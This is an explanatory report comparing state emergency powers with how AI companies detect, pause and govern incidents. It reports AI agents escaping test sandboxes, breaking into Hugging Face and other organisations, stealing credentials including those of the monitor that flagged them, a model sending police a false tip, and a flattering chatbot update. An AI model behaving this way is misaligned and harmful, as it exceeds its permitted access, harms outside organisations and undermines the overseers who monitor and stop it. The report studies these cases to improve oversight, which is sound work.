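A comparison of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 found that, when disasters affected the same number of people, more died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. This weakens the argument that wide powers are worth the risk because they save lives. However, the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, the difference should appear mainly where governments used them, so other differences between the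 countries may partly explain the higher death tolls.

### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), its chance during an emergency would be 3.5%.

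An earlier version of this estimate, from *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59%, also for 60 democracies over the same years. The direction seems more trustworthy than the exact number.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes a study that matched democracy ratings with records of emergencies. The ratings came from V-Dem, a research institute that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess countries' democracies, and showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. The researchers adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86% of the time.

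None of this proves that the emergencies caused the decline. A leader who already plans to dismantle a democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt can both prompt an emergency and damage democracy directly. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this problem in their title, which compares states of emergency to a fever, because a fever can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, but they can't measure its leader's intentions. The experts may also rate a country lower because of the emergency itself, which would build part of the result into the data.

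Natural disasters partly avoid this problem because leaders can't cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, but those declared over natural disasters were not. This suggests that emergency powers are not enough to ruin a democracy unless somebody wants to use them that way. The comparison is imperfect, though, since a government dealing with a flood may need milder powers for a shorter time than one dealing with a riot.

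Together, Peltz's finding and Bjørnskov and Voigt's result count against relying on strict conditions for declaring an emergency, because those conditions seem mainly to prevent emergencies that do little harm to democracy. Peltz found that abuse was less likely where there was an independent high court and where opposition parties could investigate the government. Both the court and the opposition can act after an emergency has begun.

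Case studies show how emergency powers damage democracies, but not how often. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which it chose because their democracies had already declined. Hungary has been under successive emergencies since 2015, over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine, and its government has repeatedly rewritten the constitution's emergency rules. Turkey declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and, before the emergency ended in 2018, adopted a new constitution that concentrated power in the presidency. Spain and Portugal ban constitutional amendments during an emergency to prevent this.

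### South Korea: parliament voted within three hours

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Article 77 of the constitution allows this in a war, an armed conflict or a similar national emergency. It also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it.

*A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) recounts how the country's parliament voted to end martial law. About 1,900 police officers blocked the way into the building, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. Soldiers broke second-floor windows and got in at around 12:45 a.m. Staff confronted them with fire extinguishers. At 1:01 a.m., all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, and the cabinet formally lifted martial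 law at 4:30 a.m., six hours after it began.

The vote came about two and a half hours after the declaration, but it could easily have failed. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told a commander to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members arrived. In its verdict, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*, the court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

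The balance of seats also mattered. The largest opposition party had 171, well above the 151 votes needed, while Yoon's party had 108. If those numbers had been reversed, Article 77 would have been a much weaker check on the president.

The safeguards that apply before a declaration did not work. The constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate first, but Won reports that its discussion lasted about five minutes and left no written record. People who owe their jobs to a leader are poorly placed to tell him that there is no emergency, and the interior and defence ministers, who are entitled to propose martial law, had also gone to the same high school as Yoon.

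The military's first decree banned all activity by the National Assembly, although the constitution gives an emergency government no power over the assembly. If the lawmakers had obeyed, the only body able to end martial law would have shut itself down. An AI company would have a similar weakness if a chief executive with emergency powers could also lock directors out of the system they use to call a meeting.

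Punishing Yoon took much longer than the vote. Parliament's first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December, when most members of his party walked out. A second attempt passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than the required two thirds, and suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025, four months after the declaration, the Constitutional Court voted eight to none to remove him. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, thinks the ruling matters most as a precedent, because Korean courts had condemned earlier abuses of emergency powers only after the country became a democracy.

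The criminal cases against former South Korean president Yoon are still going on. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in a case that included his resistance to arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). A lower court had sentenced him to life imprisonment in February for leading an insurrection. That case was still under appeal in late November, when the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

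It has been harder to prove that the people around Yoon were responsible. Former prime minister Han Duck-soo was sentenced to 15 years for helping Yoon, partly because he had summoned ministers so that a formal cabinet meeting could be held. On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by nine votes to three and sent the case back. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* explains that prosecutors had not proved that Han meant to help, and that he testified that he had argued against the plan.

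In the newest ruling, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced Yoon's sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. The court found that he wanted to provoke the North to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A rule that permits emergency powers only after an attack therefore gives an unscrupulous leader a reason to provoke one.

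### Canada: a vote, an inquiry and two courts

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the government declare an emergency before parliament votes on it. Within seven sitting days, the government must ask both houses to confirm the emergency, and a refusal by either house ends it. Even if neither house refuses, the emergency expires after 30 days unless parliament agrees to extend it. Once it is over, the government has 60 days to set up an inquiry, which must report to parliament within 360 days.

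Justin Trudeau's government first used Canada's Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. Protesters against Covid-19 rules had filled central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. The emergency measures allowed police to clear the protest areas and banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts.

The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. The government ended it two days later, while the Senate was still debating. The emergency lasted nine days, but it is hard to say how much the Act did to keep it short. The prospect of losing in the Senate may have contributed, but police had also cleared Ottawa by then, so the government had little further use for the powers.

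Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's high threshold, though he said he reached this view reluctantly and that reasonable people could disagree. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. He held that there had been no national emergency as the Act defines it, and that the measures had violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026.

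Rouleau's findings were not binding. The court rulings were an *after-the-fact review*, which is a binding examination of an emergency act by someone other than the people who carried it out. But the inquiry was faster. Ministers and police chiefs testified to it publicly under oath within nine months of the emergency, while the first court ruling on whether the government had acted legally took almost two years, and the appeal took two more.

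The ruling came too late to shorten the nine-day emergency. It can only affect the next one, by clarifying how serious a protest has to be before a government can declare an emergency. For that reason, having both procedures seems sensible, even if their conclusions conflict.

### The United States: a limit that lost its force

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee found that the country was still legally in several states of emergency, the oldest dating from 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop this from happening again. Under the act, an emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could also end one at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. Lawyers call this kind of power a legislative veto.

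The Supreme Court ended legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about whether one house of Congress could order a man's deportation. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

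In the United States, 34 supporters in a Senate of 100 can keep an emergency going for as long as the president likes. Ackerman's rising threshold is almost the reverse, since 21 opponents out of 100 could eventually end an emergency.

In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution. The House of Representatives then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two thirds. Under the original National Emergencies Act, a resolution passed by both houses would have ended the emergency without the president's signature.

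Presidents now renew emergencies routinely because Congress has no practical way to object. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it year after year, long after the hostages came home. The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should continue, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which set out who may declare an emergency and how, but include too little about how it should end.

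Presidents sometimes use routine emergency declarations to fill gaps that Congress has left. The main law on export controls, the kind of power the government used against two AI models in June 2026, lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept the controls running under a declared emergency until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Few people would call that a seizure of power, but for 17 years an important part of trade policy depended on the president declaring each year that the emergency continued.

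The courts did eventually stop a much larger use of emergency powers, the tariffs Trump imposed on most of the world from February 2025. He imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and cited drug trafficking for some and trade deficits for others. The National Emergencies Act lets members of Congress force a fast-track vote on ending an emergency, with deadlines counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House of Representatives avoided one such vote by adopting a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose.

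Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May and August 2025, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. By then importers had paid more than $100 billion.

The court ruled on what the president may do in an emergency, but not on whether there was one. Judges tend to find the first question easier because it depends on the words of a statute, whereas a president usually knows more than they do about a foreign danger. A company or regulator that wants its emergency rules to hold up in a dispute would benefit from specifying the permitted actions, as many blockchain protocols do in code, even if it has to leave "emergency" vague.

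Trump announced new tariffs the same day under a 1974 trade law, which caps them at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them. The law puts the burden on those who want the measure to continue, as the National Emergencies Act was meant to do.

### When the emergency route becomes the usual one

Officials can also weaken an emergency channel by using it for ordinary business. They can do this without lying about a crisis such as a war, and each use may look harmless.

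American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. They may skip these steps for "good cause", when following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked how often agencies did so between 2003 and 2010. The first two columns below come from its report, GAO-13-21 (2012), and the last column is their product.

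| Type of rule | Published without a proposal | Of those, agency cited good cause | Good cause as a share of all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (mostly those with a yearly effect of $100 million or more) | 35% | 77% | 27% |
| Other | 44% | 61% | 27% |

More than a quarter of all rules therefore went through the exception. The share of fake emergencies is smaller, because "unnecessary" covers trivial corrections and Congress sometimes sets a deadline that leaves no time for comments. But major rules are rarely trivial, and agencies used the exception for them just as often.

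Agencies can make up for some of the lost scrutiny by inviting comments after they issue a rule. They did this for 77 of the 123 major rules in the auditors' sample that had been issued without a proposal, but in 26 of those 77 cases they never responded to the comments. Agencies that did respond often improved the rule. Once a rule is in force, the people who wrote it have little reason to return to it unless somebody sets them a deadline.

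State legislatures have a similar shortcut. In about half of American states, voters can challenge a new law in a referendum. The law typically doesn't take effect for around 90 days, which gives opponents time to collect signatures. But if legislators attach an emergency clause declaring that the law is needed immediately for public peace, health or safety, the law takes effect at once and voters lose the chance to block it.

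In September 1995, voters in King County, Washington, narrowly rejected a tax to pay for a new baseball stadium for the Seattle Mariners. The next month, the state legislature passed a different funding plan with an emergency clause. The team's owners had threatened to sell the team unless they had a deal by the end of October. Opponents sued, but in 1996 the state Supreme Court accepted the legislature's word that this was an emergency.

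Washington and Oregon let a simple majority add an emergency clause, so any bill with enough votes to pass can also pass as an emergency. California and Arizona require two thirds of each house. With that higher threshold, the party in power often needs some of its opponents to agree that the matter is urgent, which may be a better test than asking judges to define an emergency.

During the pandemic, the British government confined people in England to their homes 39 days before members of parliament debated the rules. It used a 1984 public health law that lets ministers make regulations without parliament's approval if they consider the matter urgent. These regulations lapse after 28 days unless both houses approve them, but days in longer parliamentary breaks don't count. The House of Commons began its Easter break on 25 March 2020. The health secretary signed the regulations the next day,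 and they took effect immediately. Members of parliament did not debate them until 4 May.

Few people would dispute that the first lockdown was urgent, but the same procedure was harder to defend months later, when ministers announced measures well before publishing them. On 14 July they said that face coverings would become compulsory in English shops on the 24th, but they published the regulations only on the 23rd. In June the Commons debated changes to the lockdown that newer regulations had already replaced. The Hansard Society, a research group that studies parliament, counted more than 500 sets of Covid-19 regulations over two years. Ministers signed the great majority into law before parliament had considered them.

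A revolt by the government's own supporters brought some improvement. On 30 September 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that parliament would, where possible, vote on significant national measures before they took effect. The Commons voted on the second national lockdown on 4 November, the day before it began. The vote caused no significant delay, so the government could probably have held more such votes earlier.

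## How fast do AI companies respond to their own incidents?

AI companies have sometimes learned of their own incidents weeks or months after they happened, and an emergency power is of no use until the incident is discovered. A government that declares an emergency usually knows what has happened.

*Response time* is the time from the start of harm to its containment. It has three stages: detection, which ends when somebody who can respond knows about the problem; decision, which ends when somebody orders a stop; and execution, which ends when the stop takes effect. An emergency power mainly shortens the decision stage.

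The table splits four incidents this way, mostly using times from the companies' own reports.

| Incident | Detecting | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 2 days | Less than a day | Hours for a partial fix, about a day for the full one |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July 2026 | 8 days | 5 hours 34 minutes | 4 days for the main group of models, 10 for a leftover copy |
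| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Up to about 3 months | Same day | Same day |
| False tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model, July 2026 | Up to 81 days, including the time taken to tell the police | By 9 October | By 9 October |

Detection took longer than any other step in every case except the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI took longer to shut down the leftover copy than to detect the incident.

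### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the 27th, staff could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

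Using a quick partial fix while preparing a slower, complete one is sensible, and a system prompt suits the purpose because staff can change it in minutes. (The same convenience let someone make the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt.)

OpenAI could have avoided the episode. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, and has since said that it will block a release over such doubts even when the measurements look good.

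### The alert that didn't stop the test

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, using tools and working through a task on their own, and were supposed to stay in a closed environment. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

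OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to the security test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

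On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents communicating with one another.

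Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of them from its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's announcement and help, OpenAI might have needed much longer to work out what its models had done.

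OpenAI took longer to stop the models completely than to decide to stop the test. It reported shutting down all work involving the main group of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A company that wants to halt a model quickly therefore needs an up-to-date list of where every copy is running.

### Anthropic stopped within a day but noticed late

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July. That day staff found signs that Claude, the company's model, might have reached the internet during tests meant to be closed, and they stopped all such tests. By the next day they had identified three break-ins at outside organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the organisations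 on 27 July.

Anthropic's staff stopped the tests almost as soon as they knew about the problem. But they started looking only because a competitor had disclosed an incident of its own. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The incidents were hard to find because they involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The first search also missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' work.

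The later false police tip was a much smaller incident. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

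Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A spam filter prevented any harm, but detectives could have spent weeks on a more convincing tip before anyone told them it was false.

The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world effects as minimal and says the company briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

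This suspension is a broad emergency stop that ends when a condition is met instead of on a set date. The condition makes sense because poor detection was the problem, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the condition. A long suspension would also have a drawback, since tests without internet access are less realistic and may miss what a model would do in ordinary use.

Other companies' incidents also came to light late. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. The public learned of it on 24 September from the prime minister, who complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. These dates show how long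 disclosure took, and the companies may have noticed the incidents much sooner.

### Would faster authority have helped?

At Anthropic, authority to act faster would have made almost no difference. For months nobody knew the tests needed to be stopped, and once staff found out, they stopped them in less than a day. Legal reporting deadlines that started only when the company learned of an incident wouldn't have helped much either.

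How fast OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in depends on which decision one looks at. About 205 hours passed between the first known leak of Hugging Face's internal data and when OpenAI began stopping the test. Less than 3% of that time came after the alert. Even an instant decision on 19 July would have come six days too late for Hugging Face.

Pausing the test within half an hour of the alert would still have helped OpenAI itself, because responders could have investigated without giving the agents more time to interfere with the responders' tools. At 14:43 on 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. About an hour later, they took control of one of the underlying servers.

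OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin its stop. In Elem and Talmon's data, blockchain keyholders typically needed half an hour to contain an attack. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because keyholders may only have to press a prepared pause button, while OpenAI's responders first had to work out which of many research programs was causing the alert.

The decision of 27 June probably mattered more. Two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it, so speed wasn't the problem. They looked at real and unexpected behavior by a powerful model and judged that it could continue. A rule requiring them to pause the activity unless they could show it was harmless might have changed the outcome.

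OpenAI paused its security tests in early July, but the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. A longer pause would have helped only if the investigators had understood that the agents were sharing what they learned, which at least one team had partly seen in May. Telling the people who could stop the test what that team had seen might have helped more than giving anyone a new power.

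Testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update were also an early warning, and the company did not act on them. But stopping a release whenever one tester feels uneasy would also block many harmless ones. Delaying an update for two days to look into the concern would do less harm than ignoring the testers or giving each of them a permanent veto.

### Who can stop a model now

OpenAI introduced a rule in August 2026 that shifts the burden of proof towards those who want an activity to continue. Automated monitors review a model's actions and available reasoning, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within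 another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The rule requires only unresolved doubt, not proof that the model is dangerous, so it would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the monitors had classed the activity as serious enough. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could hardly have called it a false alarm.

A pause after 30 minutes of doubt is a reasonable default when the company can restart the work later. It would be less suitable for a public service that hospitals depend on. OpenAI's rule covers only models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. It applies to evaluations with tools and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. When this work stops, the company mostly loses time and computing power, and few outsiders would notice.

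News reports made the rule sound stricter than OpenAI did. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company immediately halts the activity if the teams can't clear the alert. OpenAI wrote that the teams are "expected to pause" it, which leaves room for someone to decide otherwise. That wording also doesn't specify whose view counts if the three teams disagree.

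The technical report on the Hugging Face incident acknowledges this gap. OpenAI plans to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It also plans to specify which kinds of behavior staff must report upwards and how the company will respond to each level of severity. If these rules had existed in June, the on-call staff could have checked whether they were allowed to let the test continue.

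OpenAI estimates that constant monitoring requires about 20% more computing power for the work being monitored, according to eWeek. Weaker monitoring could use less, but it would also weaken the rule, because the 30-minute limits start only when a monitor detects something.

Anthropic has automated its first response to some incidents. It built a classifier (software that sorts behavior into categories) to recognise when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

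When the classifier detects the problem, the response is almost immediate, as with the automatic checks on blockchain transactions. A false alarm stops only one task, so Anthropic can set the classifier to trigger easily. But it might not have caught the false police tip, because the model involved was allowed to use the internet and filled in a form it should have left alone.

People higher up still decide whether to hold back a whole model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses models and advises the company's leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety independently of management. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee gained the authority in 2024 to delay releases over safety concerns. It can therefore delay a release without proof of danger, but it can only act on concerns that reach it.

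OpenAI's leaders have also halted work themselves. The company paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September it announced another pause in training its most advanced models, a day after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, Ortutay reports. Researchers' doubts had not been enough to delay the GPT-4o update.

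Anthropic also paused some of its training and moved teams to security work. Each of those teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Setting such criteria in advance makes it harder for managers to end a pause just out of impatience.

### Removing a chief executive without explaining why

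A board's most drastic emergency power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman without warning. Its public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement.

By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

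The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it to. The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without letting Altman respond. The review also found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal.

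OpenAI's board therefore decided quickly, but it failed to carry out its decision because the employees it depended on refused to accept it. Lazar makes a similar point about a ruler who orders an illegal arrest and still needs police officers to make it, though the OpenAI board's order was legal.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out beforehand. That explains why they kept the plan secret, but not why they said so little once he was gone. Employees had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without being able to examine the accusation against him, and the board had prepared nothing that might have persuaded them.

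A better explanation might still have failed. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for them to threaten to leave. But the board could at least have kept some support, or learned before acting that it had none. A safety committee that wants to halt a profitable model could face similar resistance, so it should have a short account of its evidence ready when it gives the order.

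### Assigning roles and holding drills

Researchers who plan for a *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, also put much of their effort into preparation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani and colleagues for the research institute RAND, covers detection, escalation and containment separately. Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. The report recommends that AI developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them in regular exercises.

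An earlier proposal, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), focuses on models already in use. It recommends that companies keep control over access to their models, so they can restrict or withdraw them, and that dedicated teams maintain plans for doing so. Companies should also make clear to customers in advance that this may happen. A hospital that knows its AI service could disappear at short notice can keep a backup, which makes a sudden stop less dangerous and easier to order.

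Drills need to be harder than the ENS security council's tests, in which members only had to sign an empty transaction. An AI company could test its on-call staff at night with an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June, and see whether they pause the work, whom they call and how long it takes. The drill should continue until somebody has confirmed that every copy of the model has stopped.

Companies can test detection in a similar way, by hiding a few invented incidents among the records of ordinary test runs and measuring how many the monitors find. If the monitors found only seven of ten, the company should expect them to miss real incidents too. Before Anthropic told the public how many break-ins it had found, such a test might have revealed that its first search was incomplete.

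## Who can change an AI company's safety rules, and with what notice?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each rewrite their own safety framework, and none of them promises to wait between approving a change and applying it. At best, the public learns of a change by the day it takes effect.

### Who proposes and who approves

The table compares Anthropic's framework with two of OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the companies' own rules for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

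| Document | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | When the public learns | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | By the day it takes effect | None |
| Preparedness Framework | Not specified; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not specified | None |
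| Frontier Governance Framework | Any of several senior officials or the Safety Advisory Group | Not specified; the legal department runs the process and two boards oversee it | Within 30 days after a material change | None |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to it, and they also normally decide whether an assessment of the company's models is good enough to go ahead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose most of the directors, cannot veto changes to the policy, but it could later replace directors who approved a bad one.

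At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". For urgent risks, OpenAI has a fast track in which the group handles a report quickly while its chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leaders. The ordinary procedure has no waiting period, so a chief executive who wanted to weaken the framework wouldn't need the fast track.

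Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company promised to update the document at least once a year, and sooner if it had good reason to think adherence to the framework had been seriously undermined. It didn't promise any notice before a change.

### Changing a rule just before it applies

In 2025 Anthropic's policy required safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models above a certain level of danger. One part, the security standard, listed the kinds of thieves the company had to protect its models' weights from. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any other insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

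Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it thought a biological attack would become more likely if large numbers of people could use a model without its safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft of the weights by one of the few employees capable of it. The other danger the standard covered was sabotage by an AI system within the company, which doesn't generally require theft. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote.

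Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it applied. Anthropic's argument about biological weapons may well be right, but it would have been equally right on 31 March, when it published the previous version without this change. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought harder about insiders in the following six weeks or found that it couldn't meet the standard in time.

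A 30-day waiting period would have moved the change to 13 June. Anthropic could then have met the old standard, delayed the model by three weeks, or asked its board for an open exception. If its reasoning was sound, the delay would have cost it money without making anyone safer. But outside security experts would have had time to examine the reasoning while their findings could still affect the release.

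In an earlier case, in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because the old one had led to rushed testing. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and three days is trivial, but it loosened the rule in the same document in which it admitted breaking it, and nobody outside the company could comment before the new interval applied.

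Readers can miss a change to a safety policy if they don't read the changelog closely. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The policy's changelog explains this decision. The summary on Anthropic's web page describes the March version as "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to review the thresholds, but not the commitment it replaced.

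### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company expects to do by itself from the more ambitious measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it can't commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

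Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models whose abilities it couldn't predict.

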